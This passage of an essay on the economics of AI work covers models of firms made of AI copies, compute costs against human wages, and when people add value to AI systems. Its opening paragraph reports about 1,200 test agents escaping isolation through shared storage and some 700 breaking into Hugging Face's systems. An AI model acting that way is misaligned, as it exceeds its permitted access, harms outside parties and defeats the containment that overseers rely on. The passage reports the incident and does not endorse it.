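In the most striking case of coordination so far, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 found shared storage and used it as a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents didn't simply do their assigned tasks. Clark treats it as a sign that agents can achieve more together than separately. Both are right,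 because the agents coordinated well on something they shouldn't have been doing. Their shared false beliefs are also what we would expect if copies make correlated errors.

### Searching DNA databases

A search through a large database avoids most of these problems, because agents can read different parts at the same time without knowing what the others have found. If 950 agents searched DNA databases for unknown enzymes and finished in 21 hours, a single agent working at the same speed would need more than two years.

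But the search is only part of such a project. Somebody has to choose a promising place to look before the agents start, and if they find a new enzyme, somebody has to work out what it does. That takes laboratory experiments, in which some steps probably can't begin until others have finished.

### An economy of 14 people

People have always worked in groups too, so a fair comparison is between a team of copies and a team of people. Imas and colleagues make this comparison in an imaginary economy where 14 people write software and its documentation.

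| Role | People | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

Coders and writers are the specialists. Everyone can earn 0.25 outside these firms. When AI arrives, firms can run any number of copies at a cost of 1 each, which is four times the outside wage.

To find a firm's competence, the model averages its members' coding scores, averages their writing scores, and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

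competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, which reflects the fact that good code with terrible documentation isn't worth much. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each task, so its competence is 5, even though each member alone would score 1.8. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

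Output per member also depends on the size of the firm, m, and its members' average coordination score, k:

output per member = competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(k−1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of keeping everybody informed, and it gets worse as the firm grows if k is below 1. The two balance at

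best size = 1.75/(1−k) − 1

For specialists, k is 0.75 and the best firm has six members. In a firm of six coders and no writers, each coder produces 5.0 units and earns 1.49. Once coders can team up with writers, each specialist produces 13.8 units, which sell for 0.30 apiece, and earns 4.13, so the coders' pay nearly triples even though they haven't become better at coding.

The coordinators are the worst workers in this economy by any individual test, and would each earn 0.70 working alone. In a firm with three coders and three writers, a coordinator earns 2.41 because she makes the other six more productive, while specialists earn 4.15. The 14 people now form two firms of seven, which together produce 182 units, up from 165 without coordinators.

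### An average AI cuts everybody's pay

Now firms can rent an AI that matches the average person, with a competence of 1.686 and a coordination score of 0.78, the averages of the 14 people when each works alone. The best AI-only firm has about seven copies, each producing 4.9 units, compared with 13.0 for each member of the human firms.

The AI would tie in a test against one person at a time, yet the human teams produce 2.6 times as much per member. People on a team can make up for each other's weaknesses, but seven copies of the AI all have the same ones.

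Nobody loses her job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 because the price of what they make falls. A copy costs 1 and produces 4.9 units, so AI firms can sell a unit for about 0.20. The number of copies is unlimited, so AI firms keep expanding until the price has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20. A human firm of seven makes 91 units, which used to sell for 27.3 and now sell for about 18.4, too little to pay the old wages.

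The exact figure comes from what a person is worth to a firm full of copies. In this model an AI-only firm of size m would pay her up to

s/A + ln(1+m) × (k − k_AI)

times the cost of a copy, where s is the average of her two task scores, A is the AI's score on each task, and k and k_AI are the coordination scores. A specialist averages 5, so her skills are worth 5/1.686 = 2.97 copies. She coordinates slightly worse than the AI, which takes off 0.07 and leaves 2.90. This works like the earlier hiring rule, with an extra term for coordination. Since 2.90 is far more than the 0.25 she could earn elsewhere, she stays.

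Her pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, but what the firms make has also become cheaper, so she can buy about 14.3 units of it instead of 13.8. Coordinators can buy less than before, 6.4 units instead of 8.0, because their wage falls from 2.41 to 1.30. As with the letter writer, rent needn't fall just because software has become cheaper.

### When managing pays better than being an expert

Suppose next that the AI scores 11 on both tasks, which makes it better than every person at both, but that its coordination stays at 0.78. The best AI firm still has only seven copies. Using the same formula:

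- a specialist is worth 5/11 of a copy for her skills, or 0.455, minus 0.065 for her coordination, which makes 0.39;
- a coordinator is worth 1/11 of a copy for her skills, or 0.091, plus 0.392 for her coordination, which makes 0.48.

Imas and colleagues report these wages for their "supercompetent" AI. As the AI gets better at tasks, a person's task skills lose value but coordination doesn't, because a coordinator raises the output of every copy around her by the same proportion however good the copies are. If the AI scored 1,000 on both tasks, an AI firm would still pay a coordinator 0.39. It wouldn't hire a specialist at any wage, because she would slow the copies down more than she helped.

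These wages are poor for everyone, though coordinators lose less than specialists. If a copy costs $14.40 an hour, as in the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, a specialist who used to earn about $60 an hour now earns $5.60, and a coordinator earns $6.90.

Their advantage disappears once AI also coordinates well. As the AI's coordination score approaches 1, the best firm size grows from seven copies to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size, because every additional copy makes the others more productive. The table shows output per copy for an AI that is no better than average at the tasks themselves.

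| Copies in the firm | Coordination 0.78 | Coordination 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| 70 | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| 7,000 | 1.4 | 15.1 |

With a coordination score of 1.05, a firm of 7,000 mediocre copies produces more per member than the best human team. One giant AI firm takes over if the market is large enough. In a small market, it can't sell enough to reach that size, so firms that employ people survive. Specialists keep their jobs in those firms, but some or all of the coordinators lose theirs.

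| AI | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | Who is out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | Nobody |
| "Minimal AGI": matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 | Nobody |
| "Supercompetent": beats everyone at both tasks | 0.39 | 0.48 | Nobody |
| "Supercooperative": coordination above 1, but not better than the best person at every task | At least 0.25 | 0.25 | Some coordinators |
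| "Superintelligence": beats everyone at both tasks, coordination above 1 | At least 0.25 | 0.25 | The coordinators |

In the last two rows, 0.25 is what coordinators can earn elsewhere. A firm that still wants a coordinator needn't offer more, because idle coordinators would take the job. The last row describes an AI that has only just passed both thresholds. If it kept improving, the specialists could lose their jobs too.

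Better coordination can also remove jobs suddenly. Imas and colleagues raise the outside wage to 1 and give the AI a score of 4 on both tasks, less than half a specialist's score on her own task. They then improve only the AI's coordination. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until its coordination score reaches about 0.85. At that point, a firm of roughly eleven copies produces as much per member as a team of six specialists, at the same cost, and human employment drops from twelve to zero. Tests of coding or writing would not have predicted this drop, because they don't measure coordination.

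When AI improves at the tasks instead, the change can be gradual. In another example, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task scores rise from 3 to about 3.3. A firm that employs people and copies together replaces its specialists bit by bit, from 4.58 to none. (The model allows fractions of a person.)

### Should a team's skills be averaged?

In this model, an AI that scores 6 at both coding and writing has a competence of 6. It beats a balanced team of coders and writers, whose competence is 5, even though the team's coders score 9 at coding and its writers score 9 at writing.

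This happens because the model averages skills across the firm, which is equivalent to assuming that every member spends half her time on each task. Under that assumption, the coders write half the documentation, which they do badly, and the writers write half the code. A sensible manager would assign all the code to the coders and all the documentation to the writers.

Imas and colleagues also present a version of the model in which firms assign workers to tasks in the best way. Half of each team then codes and the other half writes, with everyone scoring 9 in a balanced human team and 6 in a team of AI copies. The people win easily. To overtake them, the AI would need to score above 9 on both tasks, which means beating the best person at each.

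Most workplaces are between these two versions. A coder has to write some emails and explain her program to the person who documents it. If each specialist spends a share f of her time on her own task and the rest on the other one, an AI of the same size and coordination overtakes the team when its score on both tasks exceeds

9f + 1 × (1 − f)

| Share of time on own task | Score the AI needs |
|---|---|
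| 50% | 5.0 |
| 75% | 7.0 |
| 90% | 8.2 |
| 100% | 9.0 |

The better a firm is at letting people do what they are good at, the longer its human team stays competitive. Better ways of handing over work would help these teams as well as swarms of agents. The wages in the 14-person economy depend on the 50% row and probably make human teams look weaker than they are.

The coordination score is an even bigger simplification, because it reduces communication, trust and shared goals to one number. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for firm size is somewhat ad hoc, and they don't present their scenarios as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that a firm's output can depend on coordination, which tests of a single AI don't measure. They propose measuring it directly, by testing how output grows with the number of copies when each copy gets the same compute.

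### What firms have done so far

If today's AI is good at tasks but poor at coordinating, the model predicts smaller firms rather than giant ones. There is some evidence for this. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. They also report that jobs and earnings fell on online freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone and skill at coordinating is worth little.

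The evidence on managers is less clear. In the occupations that AI affects most, junior employment has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, depending on the study, while senior employment and pay have held steady or risen. Imas and colleagues attribute this to senior workers being better at coordination. But senior workers also know more about their customers and are harder to dismiss, which could also explain the difference. Startups built around AI also have smaller shares of both managers and beginners. If coordinating copies were already people's most valuable work, we would expect these startups to have more managers, unless each manager can now direct far more work.

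## What if the AI is best only when it is expensive?

A firm can also put its compute into one hard task instead of running many copies of the AI on different tasks. Some of the best AI results come from runs that cost more than a person would charge, so people might keep work by being cheaper. But a firm that can't afford the AI at its best can usually afford it at a lower setting, and a person has to compete with the AI at both settings.

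### What the extra money buys

Whoever runs a trained model can choose how much compute to use on each task. They can let the model reason for longer before it answers, which gives it time to check its steps and abandon an approach that isn't working. They can also run it many times on the same task and pick the best attempt, but this works well only if somebody can tell which attempt is best.

Each further attempt adds less to the chance of success than the one before. If attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

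| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points |
| 5 | 67% | 8 points |
| 10 | 89% | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 99% | 0.3 points |

The tenth attempt costs as much as the first but makes a difference only if the first nine fail.

Real returns can diminish much faster, because some problems are far harder than others. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) set AI models 68 unsolved conjectures from a collection based on the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra eventually settled five, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts on them. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the others and never succeeded. Repeated attempts helped only with the three conjectures that Astra settled on some attempts but not all. It settled the other two every time, and repetition has so far not helped with the 56.

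### From $4,560 a puzzle to almost nothing

The best-known example of this kind of spending is from December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, on 100 visual puzzles from a set called ARC-AGI. In each puzzle, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

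| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much compute and solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Two people who tried another set of the same kind scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At its best, o3 scored lower than these two people and cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as the people ARC Prize had paid.

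The high price of AI might have protected people who solved such puzzles for a living, but only briefly. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved a comparable result for only about $12 a puzzle, largely because it made far fewer attempts in parallel. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% both on these puzzles and on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per task, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

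ARC Prize pointed out in 2024 that no amount of money spent on compute would have got o3's results out of the older GPT-4. In 2025, it found that o3-pro scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 against o3's 6.5%, although o3-pro cost nine times as much per task. The best entry in that year's low-budget competition scored 24% at 20 cents a task.

In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a case where the best setting was also the cheapest. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% and the whole test cost $26,098. At low effort it scored 17.5% and cost $38,166, probably because a model that thinks less before each move needs more moves. When the testers let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, instead of only its notes, it scored 99.9% for $18,817.

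People may still be the cheaper players. They received about $12.78 for each game attempted and another $5 for each one completed, so $18,817 would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, presumably far more than the test contains. But the earlier puzzles give reason to doubt that people will stay cheaper for long.

### A choice between three workers

Suppose a firm can get a task done in one of three ways. It has time for only one try, and a failed try is worth nothing.

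| Option | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive AI run | 90% | $2,000 |
| Person | 60% | $500 |
| Cheap AI run | 50% | $5 |

If success is worth V dollars, each option's expected gain is its chance of success times V, minus its cost. Leave out the cheap run for now. The person is worth hiring if 0.6V is more than $500, so V has to be above $833. The expensive run is better than the person when

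0.9V − 2,000 > 0.6V − 500

which means that V is above $5,000. So she is the best choice for every task worth between $833 and $5,000, and she could make a good living.

With the cheap run available, she costs $495 more than that run and adds only ten percentage points to the chance of success. The extra cost is worth paying only if the task's value, V, is above $4,950, because 0.1V must be more than $495. The firm still prefers the expensive run above $5,000, so she is now the best choice only for tasks worth between $4,950 and $5,000.

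| Value of success | Gain from expensive run | Gain from person | Gain from cheap run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$1,550 | −$200 | $245 |
| $1,000 | −$1,100 | $100 | $495 |
| $3,000 | $700 | $1,300 | $1,495 |
| $4,975 | $2,477.50 | $2,485 | $2,482.50 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $5,500 | $4,995 |

Even if the expensive run cost a million dollars, she would lose every task worth less than $4,950. The high price of the AI's best run protects her work only where cheaper runs are also poor value, so how much work she keeps depends on how good the $5 run is.

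| Chance that the cheap run succeeds | The person is the best choice for tasks worth |
|---|---|
| No cheap run | $833 to $5,000 |
| 10% | $990 to $5,000 |
| 30% | $1,650 to $5,000 |
| 50% | $4,950 to $5,000 |
| Above 50.1% | Nothing |

She could also lower her fee. If there were no cheap run, the firm would pay her up to $600 for a task worth $1,000, because a 60% chance of $1,000 is worth $600. With the cheap run available, it would pay her at most $105. As under the earlier hiring rule, the price of the alternative limits her pay, and the relevant alternative is the cheap run.

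High stakes can make her the best choice, because the firm should add the cost of any damage a failure would cause to V when it compares the three options. A task worth $1,000 that would cause $3,960 of damage if it went wrong counts as $4,960, which is just inside the range where the firm should choose her.

The numbers change again if the firm can recognise a failure and has time to try again. At least one of two independent cheap runs succeeds 75% of the time, for at most $10, which is better than the person. With four runs, the success rate is 94% for at most $20, which is also better than the expensive run. But retrying doesn't help if the cheap AI fails on the same half of the tasks every time. If the person still has a 60% chance of succeeding at those tasks, the firm should give her the ones worth more than $833 and save the expensive run for the ones she can't do. She would lose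 half her old work, but she would also get a first try at tasks worth more than $5,000.

### What AI work cost in 2026

For well-defined scientific problems, the best AI is already cheap. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. In one of them, the solver has to find a calculation about black holes in five dimensions, rework it for four, and solve the new equations numerically. These are the results for four of the agents when they could search the web:

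| Agent | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 |

Astra was the best model but not the most expensive. It generated fewer than a million tokens for the whole set, while DeepSeek generated 23 million, so the better model seems to have needed much less searching. Choosing Astra over DeepSeek cost about $3.60 for each additional problem solved, compared with $38,000 for each of o3's additional puzzles. The gap between Astra's and DeepSeek's prices leaves too little for a physicist to live on. But Chandra and colleagues chose problems that experts could solve with known techniques, and they expect more advanced ones to need greater resources.

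Longer research tasks cost more, and the cost is harder to predict. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. The average cost per task ranged from 41 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna to $26.91 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Half of Astra's tasks cost $15.24 or less, but one in 20 cost more than $90. A person who charged half of Astra's average would still cost more than 30 times as much as Luna.

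Using AI on a large project can be expensive and still cost much less than hiring people. Suppose a firm pays $120,000 for an AI to rewrite a big program that would have taken five people a year or two. If each person costs $200,000 a year, the team would have cost $1 million to $2 million. The firm also has to pay whoever supervises the AI, but supervision would have to cost at least $880,000 to make the AI as expensive as the team.

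### What a proof costs

AI has produced both very cheap and very expensive results in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. The software developer Willison (2026), who read the figure as $2,000 for each problem, noticed that OpenAI didn't say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve.

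Adamczewski and Bloom did count the cost of failed attempts, allowing $300 for each of their 68 conjectures. Astra settled two, at $218 and $247, and the four other models settled none. Trying the full set cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per success, some 40 times the cost of the successful attempts alone. Larger budgets and repeated attempts raised the number settled to five and the total cost to over $220,000, so the three additional results cost more than $60,000 each. These figures may overstate the cost of finding a proof, because the model also had to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

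| Result | Cost of compute |
|---|---|
| Ten long-open problems (OpenAI, August 2026) | About $200 each, apparently without failures |
| First two Erdős conjectures | About $10,000 each, with failures |
| Next three Erdős conjectures | More than $60,000 each, with failures |
| Navier–Stokes problem | "Millions of dollars" |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's executives gave reporters the Navier–Stokes figure, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company's agents wrote 300 billion tokens while working on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Willison calculates that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of them went to Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so its true costs could be quite different.

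Most proofs don't need such an expensive run. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came mostly from a single prompt to a single agent. Solving one exceptionally hard problem did take the expensive run, but no mathematician had been able to solve it for less.

### The price of an hour's work

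Another way to compare an AI with a person is by the cost of having the AI do work that would take the person an hour. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used one of METR's charts to estimate what models cost per hour of human work on software tasks.

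| Worker | Cost per hour on shorter tasks | Cost per hour near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Eight hours of a person's work cost eight times as much as one hour. Each model has a "sweet spot", the task length at which its hourly cost is lowest, and beyond it the total cost rises faster than the length of the task. Ord considers a model nearly saturated when spending 10% more lengthens the tasks it can do by only 1%. At that point o3 cost almost three times as much as an engineer and failed half the time.

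Ord concluded that the hourly cost of the best AI was probably rising, and that practical use would fall further behind METR's headline results. The evidence for this is weak. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and probably too high. His method also exaggerates the cost. It takes the budget a model needs on every task to reach a given time horizon and divides it by that horizon. But the budget has to be large enough for the longest tasks in the test, and most tasks use only a fraction of it. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

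In the same data, leading models did tasks near their time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share didn't rise as the models improved. The figure counts only successful runs, which may be cheaper, but costs would have to be more than 30 times higher to match a person's. Ord is still right that getting the last bit of performance out of a given model costs far more per hour than using it for what it does easily, so METR's results can make a model look more useful than it is to a firm on a budget.

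### A temporary price or a lasting limit?

In the three-way example, the person would stop being the best choice for anything once the price of the expensive run fell from $2,000 to $750, even if there were no cheap run. If prices halve every 1.55 years, as they recently did for mid-tier models, that would take a little over two years. The cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles fell about 390-fold in a year, and at that rate it would take two months.

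Prices for a fixed level of ability are still falling. In September 2026, Willison quoted a finding by Artificial Analysis that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding ability at less than half the cost per task. Prices for the very best models have hardly fallen, but that doesn't protect someone whose task has stayed the same, because the ability it requires keeps getting cheaper.

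Cheaper compute might not help if AI becomes unreliable on long tasks. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, assumes that an AI's cost per success rises exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to it. The reasoning is easiest to see with a half-life, h, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. If it has a constant chance of going wrong in each hour of work, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so the firm needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If a person costs w per hour of work and one AI attempt costs k, the AI is cheaper as long as

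t < h × log₂(w/k)

If a person costs $120 an hour and an AI with a half-life of two hours costs $1.20 for the same work, the AI is cheaper for tasks of up to about 13 hours. Making compute ten times cheaper raises that limit only to about 20 hours, while doubling the half-life raises it to about 27. Stakenborg concludes that reliability matters far more than price.

This limit would last if half-lives did not change, but METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months. A firm can also avoid the limit by dividing the task. With a half-life of two hours, the AI would need 256 attempts on average to finish an undivided 16-hour task. If the firm can split the task into eight two-hour pieces and check each one, each piece takes two attempts on average, and the total cost is twice that of a single attempt at the whole task. The limit remains for long tasks that nobody can check until the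 end, such as a business strategy or a clinical trial.

### Who gets the AI at its best?

Some of the most capable AI isn't for sale. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its Millennium Prize effort and decided which problems would get the compute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, which had begun to look the most promising, and gave up whatever progress those agents would have made on the others.

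People outside the AI companies can't choose to run AI at its most expensive. The Grey Enlightenment blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that individual mathematicians can hardly compete with people who can use an AI company's computers. Axios asks what happens when a company that sells tools to scientists can also outspend them on the same problem. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, but the offer covers only released models. Those are enough for routine calculations that cost a few dollars each.

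Where firms can buy the best AI, its price depends on whether compute or worthwhile problems run out first. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) models this. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1,000 and an AI solves 70% of the problems it attempts, so an attempt is worth $700 on average. If there is too little compute to attempt every problem, firms bid the price of an attempt up to $700. Everyone then has work, because an hour of human effort saves valuable compute.

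If there is more compute than the problems require, some of it sits idle and the price of compute falls to zero. The $700 then goes to whoever controls the problems, such as a company with customers to serve. If the AI needs no human help, people with less knowledge than the AI lose their jobs, while those with more keep working on the problems it can't solve. If every problem still needs some human act, everyone keeps working and people receive all the income.

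Firms can also create new problems for AI to work on. Somebody has to turn a vague need into a definite task, supply the data and arrange a way to check the result. Garicano calls the cost of this work the "packaging cost". If packaging costs $200, firms keep creating problems until compute is scarce again and the compute for an attempt costs $500. If packaging costs $800, more than the attempt is worth, they stop, and compute stays free. Garicano therefore thinks cheaper packaging would help workers, even though it would give AI more to do.

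The model has only one kind of AI, but the same reasoning applies to choosing among the three workers. If many firms have valuable problems and the price of the expensive run rises from $2,000 to $6,500, the person becomes the best choice for tasks worth between $4,950 and $20,000. If there are too few such problems and the price falls by just over $15, she isn't the best choice for any task.

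## Does a person add anything to a system that is better alone?

A firm doesn't have to choose between a person and an AI. It can use both, for example by having a radiologist look at scans that an AI has already read. Whether this is worth doing depends on her **marginal contribution**, which is how much better the result is with her involved than without her:

marginal contribution = result of AI and person together − result of AI alone

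The formula doesn't include the person's own score without the AI. Suppose a proofreader fixes three mistakes in a book that a better proofreader has already corrected. She has contributed three corrections, even if she would have missed fifty of the mistakes he caught. Her contribution can also be negative if she introduces errors into sentences that were right.

### When should she overrule the AI?

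Suppose an AI and a person answer the same yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76% | 19% |
| AI wrong | 4% | 1% |

The person and the AI disagree on 23% of the questions, and the AI is right in about 83% of those cases. The pair is right 80% of the time if it always uses the person's answer and 95% if it always uses the AI's, in which case she contributes nothing.

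To contribute something, she has to know when to overrule the AI. Say she overrules it in a share a of the disagreements where she is right, and in a share b of those where she is wrong. The pair's accuracy, in percent, is then

95 + 4a − 19b

She improves the result only if a is more than 4.75 times b. If she overrules the AI in half of the cases where she should and a fifth of those where she shouldn't, her judgement is clearly better than chance, but a is only 2.5 times b, so accuracy falls to 93.2%.

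This gets harder as the AI improves, because the AI's mistakes become rarer while hers don't.

| AI's accuracy | How often the AI is right when they disagree | How large a must be compared with b |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | More than equal |
| 95% | 83% | More than 4.75 times |
| 99% | 96% | More than 25 times |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | More than 250 times |

She can meet such a standard if she knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose that on a tenth of the questions she has private information that settles the answer, and that she defers on the rest. Accuracy rises to

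0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 100% = 95.5%

Suppose adding a person to the system raises its accuracy by half a percentage point. That gain is worth $50 per question if a wrong answer costs $10,000, but only 50 cents if it costs $100. If she earns $60 an hour and needs six minutes to read each question, she costs $6 per question, so a firm should involve her in the first case but not the second.

### What happened in experiments

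People have often failed to add anything. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covered 106 experiments with 370 results, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' institution. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone. If the results follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile among results for the better one alone.

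The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI at the task seem also to have been better at judging when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people and AI gave better results when the task was to create something than when it was to make a decision.

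The AI in these experiments is now very old, but that is little reason to hope that people would add more to newer systems. AI is now better than people at many more tasks, and in the experiments, combinations of people and AI did badly on tasks where the AI alone was better than the person.

A medical trial found a much bigger loss. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong. Working alone, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who could consult the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right condition from the model's suggestions.

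The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the models working alone received a complete and tidy description, which real patients don't provide. Often only the patient knows where it hurts, so without her, an AI may have nothing to diagnose. The trial shows how much information people lose when they pass on what they know, and a model that asked better questions could recover some of it.

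The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of doctors and AI models beat both doctors and AI systems. The study covered more than 2,100 realistic written cases and over 40,000 diagnoses by people and models. Adding one model to a group of doctors helped. Groups of AI models did better than 85% of the individual doctors, but adding a doctor to a group of models still helped, and when the models failed, a doctor often knew the answer.

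The researchers in that study collected the diagnoses separately and combined them afterwards, so no doctor could overrule a model or had to judge when to do so. Suppose two AIs of different design each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, and somebody has to break the tie when they disagree.

| Who breaks the tie | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the firm follows the first AI) | 95% |
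| A copy of the first AI that makes all the same mistakes | 95% |
| A person who is right 80% of the time | 97.9% |
| A third AI, right 95% of the time, with independent errors | 99.3% |

Although the person is much worse than the copy at answering questions, she is a much more useful tie-breaker because her errors aren't correlated with the first AI's. A third AI with independent errors would be better still. Whether to include her therefore depends on how similar the available AIs are, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

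### Chess teams

Chess players have tried working with computers for longer than people in most professions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but with them the match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

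In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to people, computers and teams of both. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once. Kasparov credited their victory to a better process. They were skilled at getting the computers to examine positions deeply and at deciding what to do with the results. The override example requires this ability, and the amateurs had more of it than the grandmasters, who were much better chess players.

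It's hard to say exactly when people stopped helping. In a 2014 freestyle chess event, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers alone won 42, which the writer Kevin Kelly used as evidence for teamwork. The totals are weak evidence without the number of games each side played. In 2017 a program called Zor won a large freestyle tournament without human help. People therefore probably stopped improving on computers' play at normal speed in the mid-2010s, nearly two decades after Deep Blue's victory.

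Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move, allows computers, and people still enter. But nearly all top games are now draws, so even a player who adds something to the computer's play rarely wins as a result. Chess also has fixed rules, a definite result, no private information about the position, and no customer whose wishes a player might understand better than the program. Teams of people and computers may last longer in work where private information or customers' wishes matter.

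### What people still did in the mathematics of 2026

In research, the human role has been shrinking over months rather than decades. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) described a Google model that was solving professional research problems in February "under direction from expert mathematicians and scientists". By October, most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, with no expert suggesting the next step.

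People did choose most of the problems, including those that OpenAI gave its agents. Clark describes a similar division of work at Physical Superintelligence, a startup whose system runs an unreleased Anthropic model. In under three days, the system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open question from 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Staff then gave it related open problems, and while working on them it improved its own result twice.

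Choosing a problem takes little time compared with solving it, but a bad choice wastes the work that follows. A system that proved a million boring theorems would have achieved very little. People may not remain better at choosing, because a mathematician's sense of what is interesting comes partly from reading what other mathematicians care about, and a model can be trained on the same writing. She is most likely to keep her advantage when the purpose of the work is to answer a question of her own.

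Explaining a proof is a separate job from finding one. A proof can be correct and still leave a reader with no idea why the theorem is true or where else the method might work. Mathematicians can help explain proofs, but they can also ask the model to explain, and to try again if they don't understand. If the aim is for people to understand, part of this job always needs a person, because the reader has to say whether an explanation worked.

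AI has begun to check people's work, too. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, several of GPT-6 Astra's answers first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the model was right and had found errors in those solutions. Anyone who had routinely overruled the AI in favour of the experts' answers would have lowered its score. People still had to look again and accept the correction.

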